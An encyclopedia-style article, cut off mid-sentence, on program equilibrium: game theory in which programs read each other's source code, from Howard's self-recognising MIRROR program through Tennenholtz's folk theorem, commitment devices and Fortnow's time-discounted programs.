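# Program equilibrium, 1988–2014: game theory for programs that read each other's source code

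## The prisoner's dilemma and programs that recognise themselves, before 2004

In game theory, a program game is one in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other players' source code and then outputs a move. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs. Most of the interest in the idea comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who each choose the better move for themselves both end up with less than they could have had by cooperating. In standard game theory, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium if the players meet only once, but it can be one if their programs can read each other.

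The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium in 2004. The program that makes cooperation possible is about twenty years older. It grew out of a dispute about whether two rational people should cooperate simply because they think alike.

### The game played once

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Staying silent is called cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing is called defecting. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the underlying game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prisoners to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists. The payoffs below come from Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's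 Dilemma* (1988). Each cell lists Row's payoff first, and higher is better.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row earns one point more by defecting, getting 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

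Randomising does not help. A mixed strategy gives each move a probability, and a player who uses one looks at the expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by how likely they are. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column, independently, with probability q, Row expects

2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 2q − p.

Column's cooperation adds 2q to Row's payoff, and Row's own cooperation subtracts p from it. Row controls only p, so Row's best choice is p = 0 whatever q is.

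Most later results about programs depend on a player's minimax value, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who replies as well as possible. Row's best reply earns 1 + 2q, and Column makes that as small as possible by always defecting (q = 0), so the minimax value here is 1. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least as high as the player's minimax value. The 2 points from mutual cooperation are therefore individually rational, but the lone cooperator's 0 is not.

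### What repetition adds

Threatening to hold a defector down to 1 is useful only if there is a later round in which to carry out the threat. Suppose that the two players meet in infinitely many rounds, and that each values a payoff one round later at a fraction δ of its value now. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who keeps to this rule gets 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A player who breaks it by defecting first gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more.

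The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. It says that every feasible and individually rational payoff can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game. A payoff is feasible if it is an average of the game's outcomes. For example, two players who take turns defecting alone average 1.5 each, and patient players can sustain that too. The exact conditions vary between versions, but with discounting the theorem usually requires payoffs strictly above the minimax value and sufficiently patient players.

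Cooperation breaks down if the players know which round is last. Defection in that round can't be punished later, so both players defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Howard notes that in every Nash equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, both players defect throughout.

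Howard took his method, a contest between programs, from work on the repeated game. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two contests in which computer programs played the repeated game against each other. Rapoport, in his essay *Prisoner's Dilemma*, counts 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second. TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both. It had the highest total score even though it never outscored the program it was playing. Howard wanted to know whether a contest between programs could do for the single game what Axelrod's had done for the repeated one.

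### Rapoport's argument and Binmore's foreheads

Anatol Rapoport, who devised TIT FOR TAT, also gave an argument in 1966 for cooperating in a single game. Suppose both players are completely rational, know everything about the situation, and know this of each other. Row can then reason that Column, a very similar person in the same position, will make the same decision as Row, just as two good students who work the same sum get the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then 2 each or 1 each, so Row should cooperate. Howard reports that Rapoport did not press the argument strongly and later favoured another solution. Douglas Hofstadter revived it in 1983 and called such reasoning "superrationality".

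The usual reply is that Row's choice does not cause Column's. Column will do one thing or the other, and in either case Row gets a point more by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this dispute with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would not take a second box containing a thousand dollars. In both cases, philosophers still disagree about whether a player should judge a move by what it reveals about the other player or only by what it brings about. Howard also objected that "rational" has no clear meaning here until someone defines it, so the premise that each player knows the other to be rational is also unclear.

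In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore treated each player as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Play could then begin with an exchange of Gödel numbers. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes the complete text of a program, so anyone who has the number can recover the program. Binmore pictured the players with their numbers written on their foreheads. Such a player need not assume anything about the opponent's rationality, because it can inspect the opponent's whole method of deciding.

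Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that Binmore's analysis rejects cooperation in this game as irrational. In the passage they quote, Binmore argues that a rational player must be ready for opponents who reason differently, and should be able to exploit bad play. This is a strong objection to arguments like Rapoport's, because Rapoport's players choose a move, and a player who cooperates gets one point less than they would by defecting against the same move.

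The argument for defection has less force when players choose programs instead of moves. In the version of the game in Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), each player picks a machine that responds to the full description of the opposing machine. A player who replaces a cooperative program with a more exploitative one may therefore also change the opponent's move. Rubinstein finds nothing illogical in the rule "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me". He is more doubtful about "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", which is not an algorithm and does not settle what happens when both players adopt it.

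### Howard's tournament

Howard imagines a tournament in which the organisers enter several copies of each program, and every copy plays every other copy once. Players with the same program are of the same type. Each player receives its opponent's program as data, so it can identify the opponent's type, but it cannot identify the individual. A program may store the results of earlier games, but Howard counts stored data as part of the program, so storing results changes the player's type.

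The obvious plan is to simulate the opponent and choose the best reply, but if both programs do this, neither ever produces a move. Program A runs B to learn how B plays against A. B starts by running A, that copy of A starts by running B again, and so on without end. Howard therefore requires an answer within a set time or number of steps, while Rubinstein assigns each player a default move in case the machine fails to produce one. Either rule makes the game well defined, but neither lets the two simulators predict each other's moves.

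Defection is better whatever the opponent does, so simulating the opponent seems unnecessary. Howard nevertheless describes a program, which he called MIRROR, that does better than constant defection against the same field of programs. It cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to its own, and otherwise it defects.

In his example, five MIRROR programs and five programs that always defect play nine games each. A defector's opponents all defect, so it scores 1 point per game, for a total of 9. A MIRROR program scores 2 points against each of its four copies and 1 point against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

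In general, with n MIRROR programs and m defectors, each MIRROR scores 2(n − 1) + m and each defector scores n + m − 1. The difference is n − 1, regardless of the number of defectors. A single MIRROR among defectors scores the same as they do, since it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Adding programs that always cooperate would not change the difference, because MIRROR and the defectors both score 3 points against each of them.

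Once every program in the field is MIRROR, a small group of invaders would get at most 1 point from each game against a MIRROR program, while the MIRROR programs get 2 from each other. Rubinstein describes the same fact as an equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. If both players submit MIRROR, each gets 2, and a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation is still a dominated move in the game that the programs play. He adds, leaving the proof as an exercise, that the construction extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma to any outcome that each player can enforce by threatening the other with a single punishing move.

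### How a program can recognise itself

All this assumes that MIRROR can exist, which is not obvious. The program receives its opponent's text but not its own. It also cannot simply contain a complete copy of itself for comparison, because it would need instructions for using the copy as well, making the program longer than the copy.

Howard gets round this by quotation. Let T be a piece of text containing instructions. MIRROR consists of T followed by T again, the second time in quotation marks. The instructions in T work as follows:

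1. Read the opponent's program and check that its first part is the same as the text inside the quotation marks at the end of this program.
2. Check that the remainder of the opponent's program is that same text once more, inside quotation marks.
3. If both checks succeed, the programs are identical, so cooperate. If either fails, defect.

The text inside the quotation marks is T. An opponent passes the first check only if it begins with T, and the second only if it continues with T in quotation marks and then stops. Only MIRROR's own text passes both. MIRROR uses T twice, once as instructions and once as data to compare, so it doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself.

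A quine is a program that reproduces its own source code without being given it, and MIRROR's self-check relies on the same device. Howard also wrote the check in BASIC, a simple programming language. His listing has eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines stored as data, and a closing END. The program goes through the stored lines twice, comparing them first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data. The general result behind this is Kleene's recursion theorem, from computability theory, which guarantees that a computable rule can refer to the code of the program that carries it out.

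R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had independently established the result before Howard, and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard says in a note that he discovered this as his paper was about to go to print. Barasz and colleagues credit both men, and call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its exact copies.

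Howard describes a program that inspects only the subroutine its opponent uses for the prisoner's dilemma, so two such programs could differ in everything else and still cooperate. This is his reply to the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual, so that no game takes place. He also describes a pair of programs, P and Q, that recognise each other but not themselves, so cooperation here does not depend on the players being identical. The players still have separate interests. If each cared about the sum of the two payoffs, each would do better by cooperating whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma.

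### A faster program that copies its forecast

Simulation does work if one computer is fast enough. Howard imagines "superior" programs that always have time to calculate what an "inferior" program will play against them. A superior program can adopt the strategy he named TAT-FOR-TAT, which forecasts the opponent's current move and plays the same move, whereas TIT FOR TAT copies the previous one.

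The inferior program now gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, since the other two outcomes can no longer occur. It is in the position of the chooser in Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor's reliability depends on computing speed. Someone who writes a program for a slow computer and has the source code of TAT-FOR-TAT should make the program cooperate with TAT-FOR-TAT and with copies of itself, and defect otherwise.

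If several people do this independently, the result is one superior type and several inferior types, each of which defects against the other inferior types. The superior programs do best because every program cooperates with them. With three inferior types of five copies each, a superior program finishes ten points ahead of an inferior one, because the inferior program scores one point less against each of the ten programs of the other two inferior types.

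This calculation assumes that the superior programs also cooperate with each other, which requires MIRROR's self-check. Suppose a version of TAT-FOR-TAT without this check simulates its opponent for at most N steps and defects if it has no answer by then. Against its own copy, it would have to finish simulating a program that is also running a simulation. That takes more than N steps, so both copies run out of time and defect.

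Raising N gives a hierarchy of programs. A program that always stops takes a finite number of steps against a given opponent, so a program with a large enough N can forecast it. But Howard writes that there is "no godlike program superior to all others". For any forecaster that always gives an answer, one can write a program that runs the forecaster on the program's own code and does the opposite of the prediction, so the forecaster fails on at least that opponent. Rubinstein describes such a machine, which is never predicted correctly, and builds it with the same self-recognition that MIRROR uses.

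### Rewordings and kin

Howard himself saw the main weakness of MIRROR. Anyone can add a few spaces to one line of the program and make the matching change in the stored copy. The new program still recognises itself, but its text differs from the original's, so the two defect against each other. Ten identical MIRROR programs would score 18 each. If they were split into two groups of five that differed by a space, each program would score 13, no better than if the other group were all defectors. Howard called it a genuine problem how to cooperate more widely without being open to exploitation by players who do not reciprocate.

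Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000) explains why a program cannot solve this problem by cooperating with every program that behaves the same way, however it is written. By Rice's theorem, a basic result of computability theory, no program can decide in every case whether another program computes a given function. Programs therefore need a narrower test of similarity, one that they can always finish.

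Nakayama's test uses padding, drawn from a finite list of redundant instructions that have no effect on what a program computes. The descendants of a program are the program itself and every program made by adding instructions from the list to its end. Two programs are kin if they descend from a common ancestor. This can be checked by a finite search, because under his coding an ancestor never has a larger code number than its descendants. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent is kin to it. Its descendants compute the same function, so they follow the same rule and cooperate with one another. MIRROR is the special case in which the list is empty.

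The infinite family improves on a single text, but it covers only the rewordings that the list allows. A program with an extra space in the middle of a line, as in Howard's example, would still not be recognised.

A program can always decide whether another program belongs to the family, but no program can always decide whether another computes the family's function, so some program outside the family must compute the same function. This outsider cooperates with every member of the family, and the members defect against it because they don't recognise it. With Howard's payoffs, it gets 0 and they get 3. Such a program is easy to write by accident. If someone adds a space to MIRROR's instructions but forgets to change the quoted copy, the new program will cooperate with the original while the original defects. Nakayama's later *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's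 Dilemma* shows that kin-recognising programs are evolutionarily stable and that these self-sacrificing ones are not.

Two separate families still defect against each other. Nakayama considers a program that would cooperate with any kin-recogniser from any family, but Rice's theorem rules that out as well, because no program can always tell whether its opponent is a kin-recogniser. He does not consider this a serious flaw, since real players who are not kin may not cooperate either. But Howard had asked for something wider than kinship. Going much further required a program that does not compare texts, the later FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

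## Tennenholtz's definition and folk theorem, 2004

By the early 2000s, eBay users could have a simple program bid for them. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz saw such software agents becoming typical of the internet economy, and asked what happens to game theory when several of them, serving different users, run on the same computer. He built on John von Neumann's point, made in a 1945 draft report on the design of an early computer, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that the program itself and other programs can read and compare.

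In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. The choice is a prisoner's dilemma in which opening the space means cooperating. Each programmer submits a program in an agreed language, and a computer runs both. A program could name a move outright or read the other program before choosing one.

### The program game

The definition starts from a base game, which can be any game with finitely many players and finitely many moves for each. In the program game built on it, each player i submits a program pᵢ from a permitted set. The programs then run and produce everyone's moves, and Uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ) is player i's expected payoff. The programs form a program equilibrium if, for every player i and every permitted program p′ᵢ,

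Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ, …, pₙ) ≥ Uᵢ(p₁, …, p′ᵢ, …, pₙ).

This is the ordinary condition for a Nash equilibrium, applied to programs instead of moves. It is well defined only if the set of permitted programs is, so Tennenholtz wrote out a grammar for a small programming language. A program can store a mixed strategy in a variable, test whether two items are equal, and branch on the result. The items can be the submitted texts (P1, P2 and so on), variables, mixed strategies or player numbers. The built-in names MY PROGRAM and MY INDEX stand for the program's own text and its player's number, so a program can recognise itself without the quotation trick that MIRROR used.

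The language has no loops, so every program stops. It also has no command for running another program, which rules out the endless mutual simulation that Howard had to cut off with a time limit. Every branch must reach a DO command, which gives the probability of each move. In the prisoner's dilemma, DO(1, 0) means cooperating for certain and DO(0.6, 0.4) means cooperating with probability 0.6. A player who submits a faulty program gets a payoff worse than any in the base game.

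Programs need to output probabilities because some threats depend on them. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins a point from the other if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. A player who threatens to show a particular side lets the opponent win every time, but a player who threatens to toss the coin holds the opponent to an average of zero. The opponent's program can compare the text that contains these probabilities but cannot see the result of the toss.

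### Cooperation in a single game

Tennenholtz's Theorem 1 establishes that the prisoner's dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Both submit this program, which is MIRROR in his language:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0)
ELSE DO(0, 1)
```

The proof is Rubinstein's argument for MIRROR. Each player gets 2 when their texts match, and a player who switches to any other text gets at most 1.

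The proof never examines what the deviating program does. It therefore also works in a much richer language, provided that the programs still halt.

### A program for any number of players

Other games need a separate threat against each player. Player i's minimax value, which Tennenholtz calls the threat point, is

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Here s₋ᵢ is a list of mixed strategies for the other players, who randomise separately, and sᵢ is player i's reply. Suppose the players want to play a combination of mixed strategies, s, that gives each of them at least their minimax value. They all submit the same text. It begins with a table that lists each player's part in s and, for every possible deviator, each other player's part in holding that deviator to the minimax value. The rest of the text works as follows:

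1. Unless this copy belongs to player 1, compare player 1's text with this one. If they differ, play this player's part in punishing player 1 and stop.
2. Do the same for player 2, and so on up to player n, always skipping the player to whom this copy belongs.
3. If no text differs, play this player's part in s.

The players can make different moves even though their texts are identical, because each copy uses MY INDEX to look up its own entries in the table.

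A three-player game from Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, makes a convenient example. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector alone 8 points. Player 1 can make no transfer, or can move 3 points from player 2 to player 3 or the other way. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 makes no transfer, each player gets 6. Player 2 or player 3 could get 11 by defecting alone, unless the others respond. The common text would contain this table:

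| | Player 1's move | Player 2's move | Player 3's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All texts match** | No transfer | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Player 1's text differs** | – | Defect | Defect |
| **Player 2's text differs** | Take 3 from player 2 | – | Defect |
| **Player 3's text differs** | Take 3 from player 3 | Defect | – |

If player 2 alone submits a different text, player 2 can get at most 5, the 8 points from defecting minus the 3 that player 1 takes away. The same is true of player 3. If player 1 alone deviates, player 1 gets 0. Each player gets 6 when all three submit the common text, so none of them gains by deviating alone.

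### The folk theorem

Theorem 2 generalises this. The payoffs players can get in a game's program equilibria are exactly its feasible and individually rational payoffs. "Feasible" is narrower here than in the repeated game, because the players must be able to produce the payoffs by randomising separately. This excludes correlated play, in which a joint lottery picks the combination of moves. The two meanings coincide for Howard's payoffs but differ in many other games.

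One half of the theorem is that every such payoff arises in some equilibrium. Let s be a combination of mixed strategies that gives every player i at least vᵢ, and suppose everyone submits the program described above with s in its table. All the texts match, so the players play s. If player i submits a different text, every other player's program detects that only i's text differs and plays its part in punishing i. Whatever the new program does, player i then earns at most vᵢ, which is no more than i earned under s.

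Tennenholtz's printed proof stops there, but the converse follows from his grammar. Each program in an equilibrium outputs a mixed strategy and the random draws are separate, so the payoffs are feasible. To see that they are also individually rational, suppose that player i gets less than vᵢ. The grammar only lets programs test whether submitted texts are identical, so the other programs respond in the same way to every text from player i that matches nobody else's. Player i's best reply to that fixed response earns at least vᵢ, by the definition of the minimax value. Player i can submit a program that always plays this reply, adding an idle instruction if someone else has submitted the same text. Player i then earns more than before, so the original programs were not an equilibrium.

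In a richer language, the other programs could react to the details of a deviator's text. In a two-player game this would not matter, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a mixed strategy that earns at least the minimax value whatever the opponent does. With three or more players there may be no such strategy, so the converse depends more on which programs the rules permit.

The programs compare texts before anyone moves, so a player who deviates alone does not get even the one round of gain that is possible in the repeated game. The equilibrium therefore does not require patient players, and it can support a payoff exactly equal to a player's minimax value.

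In *Program equilibrium* (2011), Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with introducing the idea and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Howard had argued from a tournament of one game, whereas Tennenholtz defined an equilibrium concept for finite games with any number of players and identified every payoff it allows. Rubinstein had already covered two-player games in which each player makes a definite move, and Tennenholtz added mixed strategies and games with more players.

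Tennenholtz does not seem to have known Howard's paper, which is missing from his references. He does mention a "Howard" who studied conditional moves, and refers readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia's 2003 entry discusses a different person, Nigel Howard, who had studied strategies that depend on the other player's strategy.

### Unequal and uncooperative equilibria

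In the prisoner's dilemma, Theorem 2 implies that players can cooperate with different probabilities in a program equilibrium. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their expected payoffs are 1 + 2q − p and 1 + 2p − q. Both payoffs are at least the minimax value of 1 whenever neither probability is more than twice the other, so every such pair of probabilities is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

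Suppose the common text has player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate with probability q. The payoffs are then 2q for player 1 and 3 − q for player 2. With q = 0.6, player 1 gets 1.2 and player 2 gets 2.4. Player 1 would prefer the equal arrangement but cannot get it by changing only its own program, because any other text, including MIRROR, makes player 2's program defect, and player 1 then gets at most 1. Player 2 could lower q to 0.5, which leaves player 1 with exactly 1. Below that, player 1 would do better by submitting a program that always defects.

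Player 2 cannot cheat by a small amount either. If player 2 changes 0.6 to 0.59, the texts no longer match and player 1's program defects. In a repeated game, a player who saw only the moves would need many rounds to notice such a change.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that every pure (non-randomised) Nash equilibrium of the base game is also a program equilibrium. Each player can submit a program that ignores its input and plays the equilibrium move. Against such a program, a player who switches programs can change only their own move, which does not help because the original moves form a Nash equilibrium.

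Players still have a reason to prefer MIRROR to DO(0, 1), which simply defects. In Tennenholtz's two-player language, an opponent's program can only test whether the two texts are identical. Replacing DO(0, 1) with MIRROR therefore never lowers a player's payoff, and it raises the payoff from 1 to 2 if the opponent has submitted MIRROR. But this does not help players choose between MIRROR and the unequal program. If player 1 submits MIRROR and player 2 submits the program with q = 0.6, the texts differ and both players get 1, although either would have done better by submitting the other's text.

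DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a similar failure between two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get 0. Each person thinks the other's program will probably give way only to a program that always chooses its owner's favourite slot. Each therefore submits such a program, and they do not meet. Each program was the best choice given its owner's beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. An equilibrium requires each program to be a best reply to the program the other player actually submitted.

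### What the exchange of code assumes

The results depend on the submitted code being the code that runs. If player 2 could display MIRROR but run DO(0, 1), player 2 would get 3 against an opponent who actually runs MIRROR. Both players would be tempted to do this, so they would be back in the original dilemma. In Tennenholtz's setting, the computer reads and runs the same file, which prevents this deception. But he adds that the computer may not be what carries out the chosen moves. If the programmers open or close their own disk space after seeing the output, something else must bind them to it.

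The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about people whose intentions are visible to others: why should anyone expect a player to carry out an intention when the player would benefit from ignoring it? It suggests that such players may be better off if they can bind themselves to an irrevocable rule.

A player who could revise a program after the other program had read it would have the same opportunity to deceive. The order of submission also matters, even if no one can revise. If player 2 could submit the program with q = 0.6 first and show it to player 1, player 1's best reply would be to copy it and accept 1.2. The definition treats the choices as simultaneous, so neither player has the advantage of moving first.

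The programs must also be able to read each other's source code exactly. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, because players in most practical settings have only partial access to each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues also list among the standard assumptions that players take part in the program game.

Like any Nash equilibrium, a program equilibrium protects only against one player deviating at a time. In the three-player game above, suppose players 2 and 3 both submit programs that always defect. Player 1's program has no entry in its table for two deviators, so it checks player 2 first, finds a mismatch, takes 3 points from player 2 and stops. Player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 5, but player 3 gets 11, almost twice the 6 from cooperating.

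The players must also submit exactly the same text, a requirement Howard had already seen as MIRROR's main weakness. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two players who defect against each other because one writes in C++ and the other in Python. With Tennenholtz's general program, the players must also agree on the details of the punishments. He allows any punishment that holds a player to the minimax value, but two players who write different ones into their tables will treat each other as deviators.

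Cooper and colleagues call these equilibria "very brittle", and their three-player game shows how much harm a mismatch can do. Suppose all three players intend to submit the common text, but player 2's copy contains an extra space. Players 1 and 3 punish player 2. Player 1's text also differs from player 2's, so player 2's program defects to punish player 1. The payoffs are again 0, 5 and 11, so the extra space in player 2's program reduces player 1's payoff from 6 to 0.

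## Commitment devices, running time and contracts, 2006–2013

Tennenholtz's theorem covers only the payoffs that players can produce by randomising separately, and some games have much better outcomes than that. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of a game in which each of two players either fights or relinquishes:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
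|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better whatever the other player does, and each player's minimax value is 2. Suppose player 1 fights with probability p and player 2, independently, with probability q. Player 1 expects 10p − 8pq and player 2 expects 10q − 8pq, so they get equal payoffs only if p = q. Each then expects 10p − 8p², which is highest at p = 5/8, where it equals 3.125. With that probability, both fight at once 39% of the time, and both relinquish and get nothing 14% of the time. If they could flip one coin to decide which of them fights, each would expect 5.

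The players could take turns in a repeated game, but here they play only once. It also doesn't help to have someone flip the coin and privately advise each player what to do, as in the correlated equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A player advised to relinquish does better by fighting. The players need a joint lottery whose result binds them.

### Devices that respond to devices

Kalai and colleagues treat programs as one kind of commitment device, along with lawyers, contracts and newspaper advertisements. A commitment device picks a player's move based on the opponent's choice of device, not on the move that the opponent's device picks.

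Without this rule, commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player promises to match the other's move and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. If both promise to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the promises, the ambiguity that had troubled Rubinstein.

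In the model, an advertisement consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. In 1971, Nigel Howard had dealt with the circularity of rules that respond to each other by building an infinite hierarchy of rules, each level responding to the level below. Kalai and colleagues need only one level, because their model assigns a pair of moves to every pair of devices.

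They illustrate it with a divorce settlement that has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who always defects, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. A spouse can also do without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect. With Howard's payoffs, the results are:

| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, cooperates | No lawyer, defects |
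|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **No lawyer, defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The flexible lawyer does at least as well as any other choice in every column, so both spouses hiring one is an equilibrium. The flexible lawyer works like MIRROR, except that it recognises the other lawyer's type instead of a program's text.

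Commitment is voluntary because players can do without a lawyer. A device's response cannot depend on which move an uncommitted player is about to make, so a flexible lawyer defects even against an uncommitted spouse who would have cooperated. This also guarantees every player at least the minimax value in equilibrium, as in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### A lottery that neither player can bias

Kalai and colleagues' main theorem is that every finite two-player game has a single set of voluntary devices whose equilibria produce all feasible and individually rational payoffs, including those that require correlated play. Their devices pick definite moves and the players randomise when choosing devices, whereas Tennenholtz's players each choose one program, which may then randomise.

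Each device in the proof has three parts: a plan that gives a probability to every pair of moves, a number r between 0 and 1, and a fall-back move. A player who doesn't want to commit leaves the plan blank. The two devices then produce the moves as follows:

1. If both contain the same plan, add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part of r₁ + r₂.
2. Use the result to select a pair of moves from the plan, with each pair covering a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability.
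3. If the plans differ, or if either is blank, each player makes their own fall-back move.

In the game above, the plan could be that player 1 fights alone if the result is below 0.5 and player 2 fights alone otherwise. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, which has a fractional part of 0.3, so player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes.

Neither player can bias this lottery. If player 1 chooses r₁ uniformly at random, the result is uniform whatever number player 2 submits. When the interval from 0 to 1 is bent into a circle, adding r₂ rotates r₁ by a fixed amount, and a uniformly random point stays uniformly random after a rotation. Game theorists call such a lottery jointly controlled.

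A player could still submit a different plan. To deter this, each player draws the fall-back move from a mixed strategy that holds the other to the minimax value. In the game above, that strategy is to fight, so a player who deviates gets at most 2 instead of 5.

The fall-back moves are a problem in games like matching pennies, where the punishment has to be unpredictable. The player has already drawn the fall-back move when choosing the device, so an opposing device that could read it would win every time. Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices from the set. Their theorem therefore shows that a suitable set of devices exists, but does not cover every set that players might have.

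The proof uses infinitely many devices, but finitely many are enough for all plans whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. The same technique works with more than two players if the punishers can also correlate their moves.

The lottery can also be part of an ordinary contract. Two people who want something indivisible, such as custody of a child, could each submit the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. Under the contract, the first person wins if the numbers match and the second wins if they differ. Kalai and colleagues add that cryptography could replace the envelopes. Each person openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the first person wins if both numbers have the same number of prime factors. Nobody else can work out how many factors a number has, but the person who made it can easily reveal the factors afterwards.

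The players must still choose the same plan, and there are usually many to choose from. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the buyer and seller doing so without communicating, but think it fairly likely if the two can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding. Talking makes it easier to submit matching devices, but the players may still disagree about who should get the larger share.

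Kalai and colleagues studied what commitment could achieve mathematically and left open whether their devices were natural. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), which studies agents that learn to make commitments, argues that revealing commitment strategies or source code may be impractical for players.

### Charging programs for their running time

Tennenholtz's programs always stop because his language has no loops, and Kalai and colleagues assume that every device produces a move. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow dropped both restrictions in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), which allows any Turing machine but reduces a player's payoff the longer their program runs. The payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps and δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests setting δ to 1 − 10⁻¹², which reduces the payoff by about a thousandth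 after a billion steps and by almost two thirds after a trillion.

A player whose program never produces a move gets zero. If the other player's program produces a move, that player gets the best payoff the move could have earned, discounted for time. Payoffs in the base game cannot be negative, so no player gains by letting a program run forever.

In Fortnow's equilibrium, each player puts a random string of bits into an otherwise fixed program, which works as follows:

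1. Compare the opponent's program with this one, ignoring the random strings.
2. If they match, combine the two strings into a new one that has a 0 wherever their bits agree and a 1 wherever they differ. Use it to look up a pair of moves, and play this player's part.
3. If they don't match, run the opponent's program until it produces a move, then make the reply that leaves the opponent with the least.

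The combined string is uniformly random if either of the original strings is, so this is another jointly controlled lottery. The comparison takes few steps, and if δ is close enough to 1, the players get almost their target payoffs.

A deviating program cannot escape punishment by simulating its opponent. If it simulates without a time limit, neither program stops and the deviator gets zero. If it stops simulating after a fixed number of steps and makes a move, the other program eventually determines that move and responds to it.

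But the programs are even more sensitive to rewording than MIRROR is. Suppose two players submit Fortnow's program for mutual cooperation, but one copy contains an extra space. Each program detects a mismatch and starts to simulate the other, so neither stops. Both players get zero, whereas two mismatched copies of MIRROR would get 1 each.

### How far the threat reaches

Fortnow states the theorem for payoffs down to each player's pure minimax, which is the lowest payoff the punisher can force by choosing a definite move to which the deviator then replies. The proof reverses that order. The deviator's program settles on a move, and the punisher sees it before replying. The deviator therefore gets at most the pure maximin value,

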